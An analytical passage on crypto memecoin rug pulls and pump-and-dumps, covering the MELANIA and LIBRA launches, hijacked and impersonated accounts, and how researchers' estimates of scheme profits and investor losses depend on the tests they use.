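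Melania Trump announced her own token two days after her husband's, on the eve of the inauguration, and TRUMP's price dropped sharply as traders moved their money. The Financial Times found that 24 wallets had bought $2.6 million of MELANIA in the couple of minutes before her post and went on to make about $100 million. A few fast bots might have spotted the new token before the announcement, but purchases on this scale suggest that some buyers knew whose token it was.

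Hayden Davis, an American crypto marketer whose company Kelsier Ventures helped launch MELANIA, later acknowledged being involved in sniping the token. In October 2025, a class-action complaint accused Davis and others of running a scheme involving fifteen tokens, including MELANIA, and alleged that they had "weaponized fame to disarm diligence". The complaint did not accuse Melania Trump of wrongdoing. By then, the token had fallen about 99% from its peak price.

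### LIBRA

Davis's company created LIBRA at 6:58 p.m. Argentine time on February 14, 2025. Three minutes later Javier Milei, Argentina's president, posted the token's address on X, Instagram and Facebook. He described a private project that would fund small Argentine businesses. The price reached $5.20 in about 40 minutes and had fallen to $0.99 within a few hours. Milei deleted his post that night.

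LIBRA's quoted market value peaked at $4.6 billion. Lookonchain traced $107 million in takings to eight wallets linked to the team, and Davis gave a figure of $113 million in an interview with Coffeezilla. Both amounts are between 2% and 3% of the quoted peak value.

Bubblemaps reported that Davis had taken out about $100 million by withdrawing liquidity, using a method similar to one used with MELANIA. Some exchanges let a depositor put tokens into a pool without adding SOL or dollars. Suppose a team deposits 1,000,000 tokens, and buyers pay 50 SOL for 400,000 of them. The team can then withdraw the remaining 600,000 tokens and the 50 SOL. It has sold 400,000 tokens, but its wallets show only a deposit and a withdrawal, so an observer who counts only sales would miss them.

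The usual figure for investors' losses, $251 million, comes from Nansen and covers wallets that gained or lost more than $1,000. About 86% of those wallets lost money. The team's known takings are less than half of the $251 million. Nansen also found that the winning wallets gained about $180 million, so a good part of the losers' money probably went to outsiders who sold in time. Some of those winners could be insiders whose wallets nobody has identified.

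Davis denied that LIBRA was a rug pull. He said that he was the custodian of the money, that he had meant to put it back into the token, and that the plan failed because Milei withdrew his support. Milei said he had no connection with the project, had shared it in good faith as he did with other private ventures, and had not known its details.

Later reports complicated both accounts. The newspaper Clarín reported that two weeks before the launch, Davis had signed a confidential agreement with the government to advise it without pay. Other reports alleged that Mauricio Novelli, a trader who had introduced Davis to Milei, sold access to the president without his knowledge. According to Perfil's *Causa $LIBRA* (2026), the material in the criminal case includes deleted chats, notes about payments and an offer that mentioned Milei and his sister.

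None of this has led to a finding of fraud. El Litoral's *Causa Libra* (2026) reports that an Argentine judge dismissed the case against Milei, his sister, Davis, Novelli and seven others on October 23, 2026, ruling that the alleged facts did not amount to a crime. Perfil criticized the judge for dismissing the case without formally questioning any suspect. Milei responded that his opponents had used the affair to pressure his government, according to EconoTimes' *Milei Says LIBRA Controversy Was Used to Pressure Argentina's Government* (2026).

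The dismissal isn't final. A specialised prosecutor's office has appealed, and in early November Argentina's highest criminal court agreed to consider whether two investors may take part in the case, as Perfil's *Casación abrió una puerta en la causa $LIBRA* (2026) reports. In New York, a judge has dismissed a class action against Davis, but Los Andes' *Causa LIBRA* notes that the ruling did not decide whether LIBRA was a scam.

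The US government has sided with Milei on promotion. Alconada Mon (2026) reports in *El gobierno de EE.UU. no ve que en el caso $LIBRA haya…* that it turned down a request for help from the Argentine courts, reasoning that cryptocurrencies are speculative assets and that a politician who promotes one on social media isn't luring people into a trap. This seems a reasonable defence only for someone who didn't know the insiders' plans, and wallet records can't show who knew.

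### Why it happens in hours

Most unknown tokens never attract buyers, and the rest attract them a few at a time. When a president posts a token's address, millions of people can see it at once. They can also use the address to identify the real token, which is otherwise difficult because anyone can make a copy with the same name in minutes. Buyers would normally learn something from a token's history, but a newly launched token has none.

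The pricing formula gives early buyers far more tokens for their money, so people who understand it rush to buy before checking who owns the supply. The more followers the celebrity has, the sooner the price rises for buyers who stop to check.

Because the post reaches most of its audience quickly, few new buyers are soon left, and a token based on a joke or a vague plan to help small businesses produces no income that would attract others. Insiders then have every reason to sell, and so do outsiders, who can often see on-chain how much the insiders hold. If the celebrity deletes the post, as Milei did, the remaining demand disappears.

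These launches bring in the largest sums because operators can take only what buyers put in. The 2,629 honeypots that Cernera and colleagues studied earned their creators $7.1 million over almost four years. LIBRA's team took about fifteen times as much from a single token in one evening.

A famous name doesn't guarantee large profits, though. HAWK's insiders and NYC Token's developer probably made only about $4 million combined. The famous person may not get much of the money either. 24 wallets with no publicly known owner made about $100 million from MELANIA, and nobody has established that Milei received anything from LIBRA. Buyers who have lost money on one of a celebrity's tokens are also less likely to want another, so an operator who wants to repeat the scheme has to find a new celebrity.

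### Hijacked accounts and impostors

Some operators hack well-known accounts instead of paying for promotion. In August 2024 hackers got into McDonald's Instagram account and used it to promote GRIMACE, a Pump.fun token named after one of the company's characters. Bubblemaps found that the hackers had first bought about 75% of the supply and spread it over roughly 100 wallets. The token's quoted value rose to about $25 million in half an hour, then collapsed. The hackers boasted on the stolen account that they had made $700,000.

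The owner of a hijacked account will usually notice quickly, so hackers have even less time than a celebrity's own team. That also leaves potential victims little time to judge whether a post is genuine. When Milei posted about LIBRA, many people suspected a hack because he was a president promoting a token that was three minutes old. His allies denied it. The denial confirmed that the post was genuine, but people who bought because of it still did not know whether insiders were about to sell.

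Impostors can also steal crypto without launching a token. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) describes a New York man who posed as crypto influencers and offered to invest people's crypto. He obtained at least $1.4 million and never invested any of it as promised. In another case, the department says that a group used digital artists' online identities to send the artists' followers to fake websites. Followers who tried to collect new digital artworks there unknowingly authorised the group to empty their wallets. More than 200 people lost crypto and artworks within a few days, and the group made over $794,000.

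In a case that ended in November 2026, David Anthony Sanchez, a 36-year-old from Florida, defrauded a memecoin's organisers who wanted an endorsement from the popular streamer N3on. He posed as both N3on and N3on's representative. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez set up accounts that looked like N3on's, signed agreements in the streamer's name and sent a voice recording he had made with AI. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in crypto to him.

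Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and a judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison. The Justice Department does not accuse the organisers of planning a fraud.

The case also provides a rare court record of how much token organisers were willing to spend on one streamer's support: $260,000. Creating a token on Pump.fun costs a few dollars at most. The organisers may have paid more than the real N3on would have charged, since Sanchez had no reason to name a realistic price. They relied on documents and a recording that Sanchez had supplied himself. A short message from N3on's established public account would have been much harder for him to fake.

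## How much money the schemes take

Very few tokens are backed by a president or a streamer. Kamat (2026), in *Pump.fun Graduation Regime Windows*, counted 832,941 launches on Pump.fun alone between May 8 and June 10, 2026. Published estimates of what rug pulls and pump-and-dumps take, for periods of a year or less, run from $30 million to nearly $6 billion, mostly because people count different things. Some add up the money operators took out. Others use what buyers spent, the fall in a token's quoted value, or customers' deposits at a company that collapsed. The widely repeated percentages mostly measure how many tokens died, not how much money was taken.

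### Totals that depend on one case

The best-known estimate, from Chainalysis, is that rug pulls took $2.8 billion in 2021. The Daily Hodl (2021) reported that they accounted for 37% of that year's crypto scam revenue, up from 1% in 2020. But nearly 90% of the money came from Thodex, a centralised exchange in Turkey that stopped letting customers withdraw their funds. Thodex's customers had trusted a company with their assets, so this was a different kind of fraud from emptying a token's pool. According to Fortune (2022), all the other rug pulls in the estimate involved sham projects in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain).

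Rug pulls other than Thodex took roughly $280 million in 2021. Chainalysis put all scam revenue that year at $7.8 billion, so with Thodex removed from both totals, the rug pulls' share would have been about 5%. AnubisDAO alone accounts for a fifth of the $280 million. According to *Rug Pull Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2026), more than $58 million left its pool after about 20 hours, and people still dispute who took it.

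Chainalysis counted only money that operators took, leaving out later falls in price. DappRadar, another analytics firm, seems to have included them. Sherwood News (2025) reports DappRadar's estimate that rug pulls cost nearly $6 billion in early 2025, up from $90 million in the same period of 2024. Mantra's OM token accounted for 92% of the 2025 figure, after its price fell from about $6.30 to under $0.50 within a couple of hours in April.

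Mantra's 92% share of DappRadar's total is about $5.5 billion. That equals a $5.80 fall in price across some 950 million tokens, so it looks like lost market value rather than money that anyone took. The crash had also led only to accusations of a rug pull. Without Mantra, DappRadar's total is below $500 million, still about five times the previous year's.

### What buyers spend and what creators keep

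Chainalysis counted 9,902 suspected pump-and-dump tokens for 2022. Outside buyers spent $4.6 billion on these tokens, while the creators made $30 million by selling their holdings, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Nearly 25% of New Crypto Tokens Launched in 2022 Bear On-Chain Characteristics*.

The $4.6 billion that Chainalysis called "a substantial amount of damage" is what buyers spent, which can be more than they lost. Someone who buys for $1,000, sells for $900 and buys again with the proceeds has spent $1,900 and so far lost $100. A trading bot can do this many times an hour. The $30 million is much closer to what operators took, though it would exclude any sales from wallets that Chainalysis hadn't connected to a creator.

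The total for 2023 was eight times higher. Blockworks' *Average potential crypto rug pull makes $2,600 in profit* reports that Chainalysis found 90,408 suspect tokens on Ethereum that year, and that the people who drained their pools made $241.6 million. Much of the increase probably reflects a wider search. The 9,902 suspect tokens in 2022 were nearly a quarter of those Chainalysis considered, which implies a total of about 40,000. The 90,408 in 2023 were 24%, which implies about 375,000. Profit per token hardly changed, from about $3,000 to $2,672.

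Infosecurity Magazine's *Pump-and-Dump Schemes Make Crypto Fraudsters $240m* adds that the suspect tokens made up 54% of those listed on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges but only 1.3% of the trading volume.

Chainalysis changed its test again for 2024. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, it counts a token as a suspected pump-and-dump if the token meets three conditions:

- One address added money to the pool and later removed at least 65% of the pool's value, worth $1,000 or more.
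- The pool had more than 100 transactions.
- The pool then went 30 days without any.

That year, 74,037 tokens qualified, or 3.59% of the 2.06 million that Chainalysis counted as launched. Economy Middle East's *Suspected wash trading on blockchains estimated at $2.57 billion in trading volume* gives an earlier version of the share, 4.52%. The 2.06 million can't include most Pump.fun launches, because Pump.fun's users had created more than 6 million tokens by January 2025. A test based on withdrawals also misses operators who only dump their tokens. Chainalysis gives no dollar total for 2024, explaining that measuring victims' losses requires much more than on-chain data.

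Chainalysis's latest annual estimate covers crypto scams of every kind. The company had traced at least $14 billion for 2025 and expected the total to reach $17 billion as it identified more wallets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026). Burns Koven (2026) gave the $17 billion figure in Chainalysis's testimony to the US Senate.

These totals are little help in estimating how much money rug pulls take, because 83% of the scam money in 2024 went to high-yield investment schemes and to "pig butchering", in which scammers befriend people before persuading them to invest. Merkle Science, a rival firm, put that year's losses to rug pulls and scams at only $500 million, according to CoinDesk's *Pump.fun Hits Back at Report* (2025). Americans reported $11.4 billion in crypto-related losses to the FBI for 2025, but Khalil points out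 that the FBI has no separate category for rug pulls.

### Dead tokens and the rug pull label

In May 2025 Solidus Labs, a firm that monitors risk in crypto markets, reported that 98.6% of Pump.fun tokens had collapsed into worthless pump-and-dump schemes. Jakobson, in *‘Alarming’ 99% of Memecoin Launches on PumpFun are Pump-and-Dumps or Rug Pulls*, writes that Solidus looked at seven million tokens with at least five trades between January 2024 and March 2025. The 98.6% includes all of these tokens except the roughly 97,000 that had kept more than $1,000 in liquidity.

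This is an odd test for a launchpad, where every token starts with no real money behind it. Only about a quarter of the launches in Gafarov's records ever reached 5 SOL, or roughly $500. The share would be higher among tokens with at least five trades, but many of Solidus's seven million tokens probably never held much money.

Pump.fun's spokesperson, Troy Gravitt, replied that almost all memecoins are worth little in the long run, like most tweets and most art, and added, "That's precisely the point." He is right that a worthless token isn't necessarily a fraud. He doesn't address tokens that attracted buyers before insiders sold out, though Solidus's liquidity test can't identify those either.

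Li and colleagues use an even broader definition in their study of 6.4 million Solana tokens. They count a token as a rug pull if the value of its pool collapses or if trading stops for long enough. This is reasonable enough for warning buyers, who may be unable to sell in either case, but it is a poor way to count fraud because it includes tokens that were created as a joke and then abandoned.

The share of tokens that researchers call rug pulls or pump-and-dumps depends heavily on the test:

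| Researchers and sample | What a token or pool had to do to count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solidus Labs, Pump.fun tokens | Have less than $1,000 of liquidity | 98.6% |
| Solidus Labs, 388,000 Raydium pools | Show signs of a soft rug pull in its deposits and withdrawals | 93% |
| Chen and colleagues, 100,063 Solana tokens | Match one of three patterns: frozen accounts, a profitable withdrawal or a sell-off | 76% |
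| Chainalysis, Ethereum tokens on decentralised exchanges, 2023 | Have at least five trades, then lose 70% of its pool to one address and end with under $300 | 54% |
| Chainalysis, tokens on decentralised exchanges, 2024 | Have over 100 transactions, then lose 65% of its pool to one address and stop trading | 8.5% |

The samples also differ, so the test doesn't explain the whole range. But the two Chainalysis rows suggest how much the result depends on whether a token needs five trades or a hundred to be counted.

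Chen and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they decided what share of a token's holders must leave before it counts as a sell-off. They tried every threshold from 50% to 100% and chose 73%. The number of labelled tokens was stable up to that point but dropped sharply above it, because stricter thresholds exclude gradual sell-offs, which are the hardest to tell apart from a crowd losing interest.

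Chen and colleagues audited their labels and found an error rate of no more than 1.45% by the paper's own definition, with 95% confidence. Even among the unlabelled tokens they checked and confirmed as correctly cleared, only about 15% were still trading normally more than six months later.

Some tokens with the label may have had no victims. Even among the 117 cases that Chen and colleagues confirmed from fraud reports, the median token had nine holders and two recorded exchange transactions. Several of those holders could be the operator's own wallets. If nobody else has paid into a pool, an operator who empties it only recovers their own deposit.

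Doubtful labels can also spread from one study to the next. Chen and colleagues excluded tokens that had never moved beyond Pump.fun, partly because they took Solidus's 98.6% figure as evidence that these tokens were "obviously fraudulent".

### Following the operators' money

Chen and colleagues also traced at least $151 million in takings from tokens that appeared in the first half of 2025 on Orca, Raydium and Meteora, three exchanges with more than 80% of Solana's trading volume. For each labelled token, they tracked what the creators of the token and its pool gained in SOL and in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the dollar, and found 7,322 addresses that had made money. The dollar total is more useful than their count of tokens. Tokens that earned their creators nothing don't add to it, so labelling errors matter less.

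The total leaves out a lot. This method could miss an operator who creates a token from one wallet and dumps it from ten others. Sell-offs made up 79% of the labelled tokens.

The largest schemes also seem to be missing from the data. LIBRA traded on Meteora in those months, and its team's eight known wallets took an average of more than $13 million each, but no address in the data took more than $10.6 million. This is probably because Chen and colleagues first removed any token that still had five or more transactions an hour, and famous tokens often keep some traders after they crash. Chainalysis's tests require a dead or nearly empty pool, so they would tend to miss such tokens too.

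However, $151 million appears too high for the addresses the paper does cover, based on its own figures. It lists 6,612 addresses that gained an average of 59.96 SOL, or about 396,000 SOL in total. The stated value of $133 million would require a price of $336 per SOL, but SOL stayed below $300 throughout the period. At a more typical price of around $160, the total would be worth about $63 million. The stablecoin figures are also inconsistent. The average for 850 addresses implies a total of $9.2 million, less than the largest address alone received.

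The $151 million figure has errors in both directions, so it shows the scale only roughly. Doubling it wouldn't give a reliable annual figure, because Chen and colleagues found that rug pulls become more common when SOL's price is high, and the price was unusually high in January 2025.

In *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and Sniper Bots*, Sassi (2023) and three co-authors estimate that rug pulls completed within a day made $240 million in profit on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, from the start of those blockchains to March 2022. That is close to Chainalysis's total for Ethereum in 2023, although the periods and methods differ. Ordinary rug pulls therefore probably earn their operators hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all blockchains. Totals reach the billions only when they include a case as large as Thodex, paper losses or a token linked to a very famous person.

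### What one scheme brings in

Most schemes take very little, and a few take enough to dominate the totals.

| Sample | What researchers measured | Typical amount | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidus Labs, Raydium pools | Money withdrawn from a pool | Median $2,832; a quarter under $732 | $1.9 million |
| Chainalysis, 9,902 tokens, 2022 | Creators' profit per token | Average about $3,000 | – |
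| Chainalysis, 90,408 tokens, 2023 | Profit per token | Average $2,672 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 6,612 addresses | Gains in SOL per address | Median 6 SOL (about $1,000) | 4,577 SOL (about $730,000) |
| Chen and colleagues, 850 addresses | Gains in stablecoins per address | Median $38 | $10.6 million |

The averages probably overstate what an ordinary scheme takes, since a few large ones pull them up. Solidus's median can also overstate the take, because it measures what operators withdrew, which can include their own deposit. In the cases that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the median pool had grown by only about 8%. If the typical Raydium pool grew as little, buyers would have supplied about $200 of the $2,832 withdrawn.

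Solidus's two headline findings also shouldn't be combined, because the 98.6% is for Pump.fun tokens and the $2,832 is for funded Raydium pools. Applying both to the launches Kamat counted would imply that operators took more than $2.3 billion in about a month, fifteen times what Chen and colleagues traced in half a year.

Very few of these schemes raise millions of dollars in days, despite the popular idea that they do. Solidus found about 361,000 suspect pools on Raydium, and the largest withdrawal, from a token called MToken, was under $2 million. By Chen and colleagues' count, operators took $151 million from 76,469 tokens, so at most 151 of those tokens, or about one in 500, could have brought in at least $1 million each. Adding the missing wallets would raise that limit, but operators would need to have hidden an enormous amount for million-dollar schemes to be common.

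At least three quarters of the suspected pump-and-dumps in Chainalysis's 2024 data lasted less than a day, although a few longer ones raised the average to 6.2 days.

Some schemes do take millions that quickly. AnubisDAO's pool lost its $58 million in under a day, and a lawsuit over a memecoin called M3M3 alleges a rug pull worth $69 million. The TRUMP and LIBRA memecoins brought in more than either. People remember these cases partly because small ones, such as a $700 withdrawal from a token with nine holders, don't make the news.

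Other reports give enormous sums because they count a token's quoted value as money taken. DePaul University's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls* says the *Squid Game* token was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. That is about 600,000 times what its makers are thought to have taken.

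## Operators who launch token after token

A single scheme that brings in $1,000 or $3,000 isn't much of an income, so many operators run one after another. Launching a token costs so little that an operator can afford to have most of them fail.

### Tokens made to last a day

The estimate that one-day rug pulls made $240 million comes from *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2022). The study covered about 1.4 million tokens created on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain up to March 2022. Around 60% were active for less than a day. Most creator addresses made only one token, but the busiest 1% made between a fifth and a quarter of the total.

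One address on BNB Smart Chain created 17,936 tokens under just 76 names, with a median life of 45 minutes. The blockchain was less than two years old, so this address averaged at least 26 tokens a day. On June 7, 2021, it created a token named after the website OnlyFans, and 12 seconds later it opened a pool with 20 BNB, then worth about $7,180. Twelve addresses spent a total of $958 on the token. Two hours after the launch, the creator withdrew the deposit and the buyers' $958.

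Cernera and colleagues then looked for other pools in which someone had made a single deposit and withdrawn it within a day.

| | BNB Smart Chain | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| One-day rug pulls | 266,340 | 21,594 |
| Addresses behind them | 116,516 | 16,539 |
| Average cost in fees | About $10 | About $400 |
| Share that made a profit | 39% | 62% |

On BNB Smart Chain, most of these schemes lost money. But the operator got the deposit back either way, so a failure usually cost only the fees. Successful schemes in which the creator hadn't traded in the pool gained 0.11 BNB on average, enough to pay for nearly four failures. The $240 million that Cernera and colleagues estimated in the final version of the study averages roughly $830 per rug pull.

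Sniper bots may explain why so many tokens found buyers without any promotion. Cernera and colleagues identified 130 addresses on BNB Smart Chain that had each traded in at least 100 of the rug-pull pools, on average within 15 seconds of the pool's opening. Together, they had traded in about 87% of all the rug-pull pools and made more than a fifth of the trades. On Ethereum, 64 similar addresses had traded in 30% of the pools. Many buyers of these tokens were therefore programs that bought almost anything new, so the operators could make sales without persuading anyone.

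### One operator behind many addresses

Cernera and colleagues treated each address as a different person, though they acknowledged that one operator could use several. Huynh, Cervenjak and colleagues (2024), in *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones*, traced money between addresses. They collected about 632,000 one-day rug pulls on Uniswap and PancakeSwap up to July 2024, carried out from 384,000 addresses.

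The payments often formed a star or a chain. In a star, one central address funds at least five scam addresses, collects their takings, or does both. In a chain, each address finishes its scams and then sends money to the next. These patterns and some more complicated versions cover 37% of the scam addresses on Uniswap and 44% on PancakeSwap. The longest chain ran through 713 addresses.

Warnings about individual addresses are much less useful when an operator uses a chain of them. Etherscan, a website where people look up Ethereum transactions, had labelled one address in a chain of 23 as a scam. That address had sent 74 ether to another in the chain, which was used for another rug pull and had no label.

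Huynh and colleagues also clustered addresses that had paid each other directly or worked on the same pool. About 43% of the addresses fell into a cluster. Among tokens whose creators had published the code, similarity averaged 73% to 74% within a cluster and 21% to 27% between clusters. This is good evidence that many clusters have a single operator, since a template that everyone used would make tokens similar across clusters too. But a single payment can merge two clusters, so the largest, with 23,399 addresses, may well combine several operators.

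### Profits that disappear when the wallets are combined

The clusters also show that some seemingly profitable schemes made almost nothing. The creator of a token called PUMPKIN put about 2 ether into its pool and took out 9.27 after 37 minutes, an apparent profit of more than $11,000. But two other addresses in the same cluster had spent 7.1 ether on the token. If one operator controlled all three, most of the withdrawal was the operator's own money, and the real profit was 0.12 ether, or about $180.

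Huynh and colleagues found that ignoring such purchases inflates the average profit by at least 32% on Uniswap and 24% on PancakeSwap. The true figures could be higher, because an operator's helpers may include addresses that never ran a scam and so aren't in the data. The $240 million estimate subtracts only what each pool's creator spent on trades, so it also leaves out helpers' purchases. Applying the same correction to the whole estimate would reduce it to about $190 million. That reduction may be too large, because Huynh and colleagues measured the inflation only among clustered addresses.

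After the correction, the average cluster made 2.99 ether on Uniswap and 10.6 BNB on PancakeSwap. That is about $4,500 and $3,200 at $1,500 per ether and $300 per BNB, which are typical of the prices these studies use. Each amount is a whole cluster's total over up to four years.

CertiK, a blockchain security company, has published a much larger figure for groups that promote tokens through Telegram. It counted 46,526 rug pulls on Ethereum between November 2023 and early August 2024, and reported that the groups spent about 149,800 ether and "profited" 282,700 ether, worth around $800 million. The 282,700 looks like the groups' total takings. If so, their profit after subtracting what they spent was about 132,900 ether, or $376 million. That would be 2.9 ether per token, close to the 2.7 that Huynh and colleagues found on Uniswap before their correction. Counting the whole 282,700 as profit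 would give 6.1.

### Seventy-eight large groups on Solana

Chen and colleagues found 78 large groups among the addresses behind their 76,469 labelled Solana tokens, counting a group as large if its addresses and tokens added up to more than 50. In 16 of these groups, a single address had launched all the tokens. The other 62 involved several addresses.

The median group had 48.5 tokens and made $5,052, which is roughly $100 per token. The mean was $56,504 because a few groups made far more than the rest. The most successful made $988,894, more than a fifth of the total for all 78, and the least successful made $6.50. VAULT and its linked honeypots made roughly $80,000, which is above the mean for these groups.

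The dollar amounts may be too low. One group gained 8,448 SOL. At $160 per SOL, a typical price for the period, that would be worth about $1.35 million, which is more than the reported maximum for any group. Correcting the prices could also raise the median, but it would probably still be a modest sum for launching nearly fifty tokens.

Chen and colleagues describe two structures. In a star, the surrounding addresses create tokens or pools, and all the profits end up at one central address. In a cluster, partners work together repeatedly and divide the labour. Some create tokens in batches, while others supply the pool's first deposit, move the price or collect the money.

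The central address in a star often launched dozens or even hundreds of tokens in a short time and repeated nearly the same steps with each one. Chen and colleagues infer from the transactions that automated scripts did this. They don't describe any actual software, but a person probably couldn't do this by hand. A script probably also controlled the BNB Smart Chain address that opened a pool 12 seconds after creating its token, though none of this requires AI.

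### Repeat launches on Pump.fun

Chen and colleagues studied only tokens that had reached an ordinary pool. Gafarov's study of serial exits covers Pump.fun tokens from their first trade. It uses nine recordings made between April 2024 and December 2025, each lasting one to three and a half days, with 424,216 launches in total. Gafarov linked creators through the SOL that had funded their wallets.

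Gafarov examined 1,657 groups that had each bought into at least ten of their own tokens, counting only tokens whose curves had reached 5 SOL. The groups took out more than they spent on 79% of these tokens, and 90% of the groups were ahead overall. But the median group's total gain was only 10.4 SOL, or about $1,300 to $2,500, based on average SOL prices that ranged from $122 to $240 across the recordings.

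A tenth of the tokens supplied 62% of the gains. The 79% figure also leaves out most launches, because only about a third of tokens reached 5 SOL, so an operator can't expect four out of five new tokens to make money.

At most 1.8% of the wallets in the groups with the most obvious repeated collapses turned up in such a group in another recording. Operators may have switched to new wallets or given up, and the records don't show which. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 10.4 SOL by the number of recordings that would fit into a year.

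### Why cash flow isn't profit

Gafarov's figures measure cash flow: the SOL a group received from selling its own tokens minus the SOL it spent buying them, usually in each token's first hour. They exclude fees, unsold tokens, the creator's share of trading fees and anything the group did through wallets that Gafarov hadn't linked to it.

Fees alone can turn a gain into a loss. Gafarov checked 216 trades and found that the typical buyer paid about 2% more than the recorded amount, while the typical seller received about 2% less. A group that bought tokens for 5 SOL and sold them for 5.15 would gain 0.15 SOL before costs, but lose about 0.05 SOL after paying about 0.20 SOL in costs.

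Sixty-two groups met a stricter test, having each sold during at least three sharp price collapses. The collapses were much more concentrated in particular groups than chance would explain. In February 2025, for example, 32 groups had at least three collapses, compared with about seven when Gafarov shuffled the group labels at random.

Those 32 groups had the best results in the study. They launched 3,705 tokens in 31 hours and took out 3,936 SOL more than they spent, or about $780,000. Estimated trading costs reduce that to about 2,693 SOL, or $533,000. In April 2024, the same adjustment turned a combined gain of 56 SOL into a loss of 17 SOL.

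In other periods, the result depends on choices that have nothing to do with how the operators behaved. These are five calculations for May 2025:

| Method | Groups | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| First-hour cash flow | 6 | −192 SOL |
| The same, after estimated trading costs | 6 | −431 SOL |
| Cash flow over the whole recording, plus unsold tokens | 6 | −167 SOL |
| The same, but leaving out linked early buyers | 2 | +259 SOL |
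| Whole recording plus unsold tokens, with collapses identified from the SOL on the curve | 6 | +648 SOL |

The first four calculations identify collapses from token prices, which can be wrong for individual trades. Gafarov prefers the method in the last row because it relies only on the SOL on the curve. A group looks more profitable if the calculation no longer counts some early buyers of its tokens as members. With only six groups, a single large one can also determine the total. It is therefore unclear whether these operators made money that month.

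### Attention and fees

In the simulation described at the start, every token attracted plenty of buyers, and the team gained an average of 29.6 SOL per token. Most tokens on the real Pump.fun attract very few buyers, so Gafarov built a second version to match. In that version, the team lost an average of 0.49 SOL per launch and made money on only 22% of its tokens. In the 10% of launches that attracted the most attention, it gained an average of 4.31 SOL.

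Repeating the scheme made the average loss larger. Over 50 launches with a 1% fee on each trade, the team lost an average of 24 SOL. Without fees it would have gained 36 SOL, and with a 2% fee it would have lost 87 SOL. Doubling the attention the typical token received turned the 24 SOL loss into a gain of almost 10 SOL.

Gafarov warns against treating these amounts as estimates of what real operators earn, and the simulated team does worse than most of the 1,657 real groups. But real launchers' results also depended heavily on outsiders. Gafarov ranked 82,333 tokens from repeat launchers by how much other people spent on them in the first minute. The launchers lost an average of 0.21 SOL per token in the lowest fifth and gained an average of 1.85 SOL in the highest.

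Some of that pattern is unavoidable, since launchers' gains come from other people's purchases. It still suggests that launching more tokens is a poor substitute for finding more buyers. The fee results suggest that a launchpad could make serial launching much less profitable by raising its fees, although honest users would have to pay them too.

### A serial operator with a name

Nearly all the operators in these studies are known only by their addresses. Hayden Davis is an exception if the class-action complaint against him is right. The complaint links him to fifteen tokens, far fewer than the median Solana group launched. But wallets linked to the team behind LIBRA took more than 20,000 times as much from that token alone as the median group took in total. Davis denies that LIBRA was a rug pull. LIBRA had a president's post to bring in buyers, and a script that launches hundreds of tokens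 can't provide that kind of publicity.

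## Who loses, and how far demand stretches

An operator who launches hundreds of tokens needs people to keep buying them. Most buyers lose money, though the typical loss is much smaller than the losses in the best-known cases.

### Counting winners and losers

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) provides the most detailed count. It covers eleven Solana tokens linked to AI trading agents, programs that supposedly invest a pool of money by themselves. The tokens behaved much like memecoins. Most peaked around the start of 2025, and they then fell by 93% on average.

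By the end of February 2026, 62% of the 925,323 wallets counted had lost money and 28% had gained. The top 1% of winners, 2,590 wallets, had made $1.81 billion, or 81% of all gains. They averaged about $700,000 each, compared with roughly $1,600 for the other winners.

| Token | Wallets | Gained | Lost | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | 26% | 67% | −$3.93 | −$14 |
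| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | 36% | 54% | −$0.01 | +$84 |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 24% | 66% | −$0.19 | +$38 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 6% | 78% | −$29.69 | −$16,614 |

Yu and colleagues estimated each wallet's profit from its balance at the end of each day. They treated an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale, then added the current value of any unsold tokens. This method counts free tokens as if they were bought at the market price, so it could understate the profit of an insider who received them, or even show a loss.

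The shares of winners and losers are more reliable than the combined loss of $191.7 million. Aiccelerate DAO accounts for about 86% of that loss but only 1% of the wallets, and one of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million. A wallet that large could belong to an exchange moving its customers' tokens. Truth Terminal's holders also show a combined gain of $24.1 million, but traders in a closed market can't collectively take out more cash than they put in.

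The losses on TRUMP were larger. Nansen's data shows that 988,905 buyers lost $3.81 billion, according to *Trump memecoin cost investors $3.8B as president earned $636M* (Dina, 2026).

### Wallets, people and unsold tokens

We can't tell from any of these figures how many people lost money. If someone loses 1 SOL in each of two wallets and gains 3 SOL in a third, a wallet count shows two losers and one winner, even though that person made 1 SOL overall. The counts also include trading bots and operators' own wallets, and thousands of customers of a centralised exchange may share one wallet.

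Yu and colleagues' total also seems to count wallets once for each token they held, because it is exactly the sum of the eleven tokens' separate counts.

Unsold tokens make it harder to say how much anyone lost. If people sell their winners and keep tokens that have become worthless, counting only completed sales understates their losses. Counting only cash can overstate them, because it treats every unsold token as worthless. The late buyers in Gafarov's September record were well down in cash but slightly ahead on the tokens they had sold.

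Valuing unsold tokens at the latest price avoids both faults, but the result depends heavily on the date. At the peak, the holders in Yu and colleagues' count were more than $2.4 billion ahead on paper, but they could not have collected that much if they had all sold.

### Why people keep buying

Researchers know much more about what memecoin buyers earn than about why they buy. The closest evidence comes from announced pumps, where Dhawan and Putniņš found support for both overconfidence and a taste for gambling as reasons people take part.

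Returns on the AI-agent tokens resemble a lottery's. About one wallet in 360 was among the big winners, and the median ai16z holder lost $3.93, about the price of one or two lottery tickets. Some people may well be buying a cheap chance of a fortune, but the returns alone can't show their motives. Free tokens and abandoned balances would also produce small median losses.

*The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) describes a market where traders compete through social coordination and the rapid spread of information. People who see the market that way may mistake luck for skill, as some members of pump groups seem to have done.

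Some traders openly call the market a casino and argue that adults may spend their own money on long odds if they enjoy it. This is a reasonable defence of buying a joke token that will probably flop, but not of selling someone a honeypot, because a gambler who accepts bad odds hasn't agreed to buy a token that can't be resold.

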